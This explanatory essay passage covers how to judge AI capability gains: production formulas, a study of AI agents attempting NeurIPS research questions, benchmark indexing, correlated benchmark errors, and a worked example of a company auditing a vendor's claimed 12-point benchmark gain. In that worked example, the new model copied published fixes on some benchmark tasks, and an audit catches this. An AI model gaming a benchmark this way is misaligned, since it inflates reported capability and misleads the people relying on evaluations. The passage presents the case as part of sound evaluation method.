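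output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort are both 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output to 1.26.

A modest rise in releases is therefore compatible with a large, real improvement in writing code. Other explanations are less favorable to AI. Some of the extra commits may contain little of value, given that the number of lines written rose about 17-fold. People may also adopt AI just as they start a busy period, although the matching and checks on earlier activity reduce that concern. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

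### Two research papers

Research is a harder test because no program can check whether a paper makes a worthwhile contribution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when data no longer fits a model's assumptions. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results.

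One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. But they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests and then wrote long papers about negative results. Their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

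The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. A fault in the harness, OpenClaw, forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost some context. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, so the harness is less likely to be the cause. They also disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

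The two papers show that good engineering was not enough to answer these two questions, so a higher score on engineering benchmarks would be weak evidence that an agent could answer them. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate for AI research.

### Evidence that benchmarks track real gains

Field results can also show that people expected too little of agents. Before the research experiment, Kirgis et al. asked colleagues to predict the outcome, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents fixed all but one of their technical problems. In an earlier experiment by the same team, an agent based on Opus 4.6 had developed and released an iPhone app.

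The newest models also tend to do well on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this pattern to put models on a common scale, even if they haven't taken all the same tests. It assumes that each model has one level of capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model's capability can be expressed as a single number and used to predict its benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If models improved only on the benchmarks their developers had tuned for, this number would predict their other scores badly. A rise across many benchmarks is therefore better evidence of progress than a jump on one.

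Gains also appear on tasks that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though better software and larger budgets contributed to those gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on developers' activity followed the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence linking better models to more output, although He and colleagues couldn't separate the two at their company.

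Benchmarks can understate progress as well. If overly strict tests, small token budgets or unsuitable harnesses hide more of a stronger model's ability than a weaker one's, the gain between them will be smaller on the benchmark than in real work.

### When benchmarks share the same flaws

Score gains on ten benchmarks may not be ten independent pieces of evidence, because they can have the same cause. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from public GitHub projects and grade solutions with hidden tests. A better harness or a doubled token budget can raise scores on all of them without any change in the model.

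From scores alone, the Epoch index can't distinguish a harness that makes every benchmark one unit easier from a model that is one unit more capable, because its formula depends only on the difference between capability (*C*) and difficulty (*D*).

Suppose each of *n* benchmarks misstates a model's gain by a typical error of *s* points, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of their average is

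*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*)

If ten benchmarks each have an error of 6 points, their average is off by about 1.9 points when the errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 4.4 points, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind cannot bring this below 4.2.

In METR's maintainer study, GPT-5's time horizon was 39 minutes when tests graded the code, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 2 minutes when maintainers judged it, level with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These horizons are rough, but other benchmarks that grade code only by running tests share the same flaw and would probably miss the same weakness in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 came first under both standards, so the tests did measure part of what the maintainers valued.

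Agreement between benchmarks is more convincing when they have little in common. If a model improves at fixing GitHub issues, playing unfamiliar games and completing freelance projects that people judge, neither memorised patches nor one weak set of tests can explain all three gains. A larger budget could still explain them, so the evaluator should keep the budget fixed.

### Judging a 12-point gain

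Suppose a vendor announces that its new coding agent solves 72% of a public benchmark's 500 tasks, up from 60% for the old one. The medical equipment maker, which uses the old agent to maintain its ordering software, could decide whether to switch as follows.

1. **List what changed.** The vendor has replaced the model, rewritten the harness and doubled the token budget. The company runs the old model in the new harness with the new budget, and it scores 65%. The harness and budget therefore account for 5 of the 12 points, and the model for 7.

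2. **Check for luck.** In the new setup, the new model solves 80 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 45 that the old one solves. Its lead of 7 points has a standard error of about 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

3. **Audit both models' runs.** Staff find that the new model copied published fixes on 10 of its 80 extra tasks. The company blocks access to those fixes and reruns both models on all the tasks. The new model now fails those 10 tasks, and no other result changes. Its lead is 5 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The company also reads a sample of failures from both models and finds few false fails or runs that reached the token limit. If the new model had had many more of these than the old one, its true lead could have been larger.

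4. **Use new tasks.** The company tries both models on 200 recent requests for changes to its own software. The old model passes the tests on 96 and the new one on 108, a lead of 6 points with a standard error of about 3.3. This fits the benchmark result but wouldn't be convincing alone.

5. **Ask the people who would use the work.** Engineers review both models' patches for those 200 requests without knowing who wrote them, and each model may revise its patch once. They accept 70 of the old model's patches and 80 of the new one's. They also accept 80% of a set of patches by colleagues, so the adjusted rates are 44% and 50%. If the models' results differ on 50 requests, this lead of 6 points has a standard error of about 4.

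6. **Measure the result at work.** For two months, the company randomly assigns each new request to one of the two agents. It records the staff time until the change is in use, including review and repairs, and any defects that appear later. Staff time falls from an average of 3.0 hours to 2.8, but the 95% interval runs from a saving of half an hour to a loss of six minutes.

Of the announced 12 points, about 5 came from a better model, 5 from the harness and budget, and 2 from copied fixes. Because the company is buying the whole agent, it can expect about 10 of those points on the benchmark if it pays for the larger budget. The new model is probably somewhat better at the company's own work too, since the results on the new tasks and the engineers' reviews also suggest an improvement. The company hasn't shown that switching saves staff time, so it shouldn't pay much extra for the new agent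 yet.

Other results would have called for different decisions. If the new model had passed more tests but the engineers had accepted no more of its patches, the company would have had reason to distrust the tests. If the engineers had accepted many more patches but staff had saved no time, the delay would probably have been in review or release, and the company would have done better to fix that before paying for a better agent.
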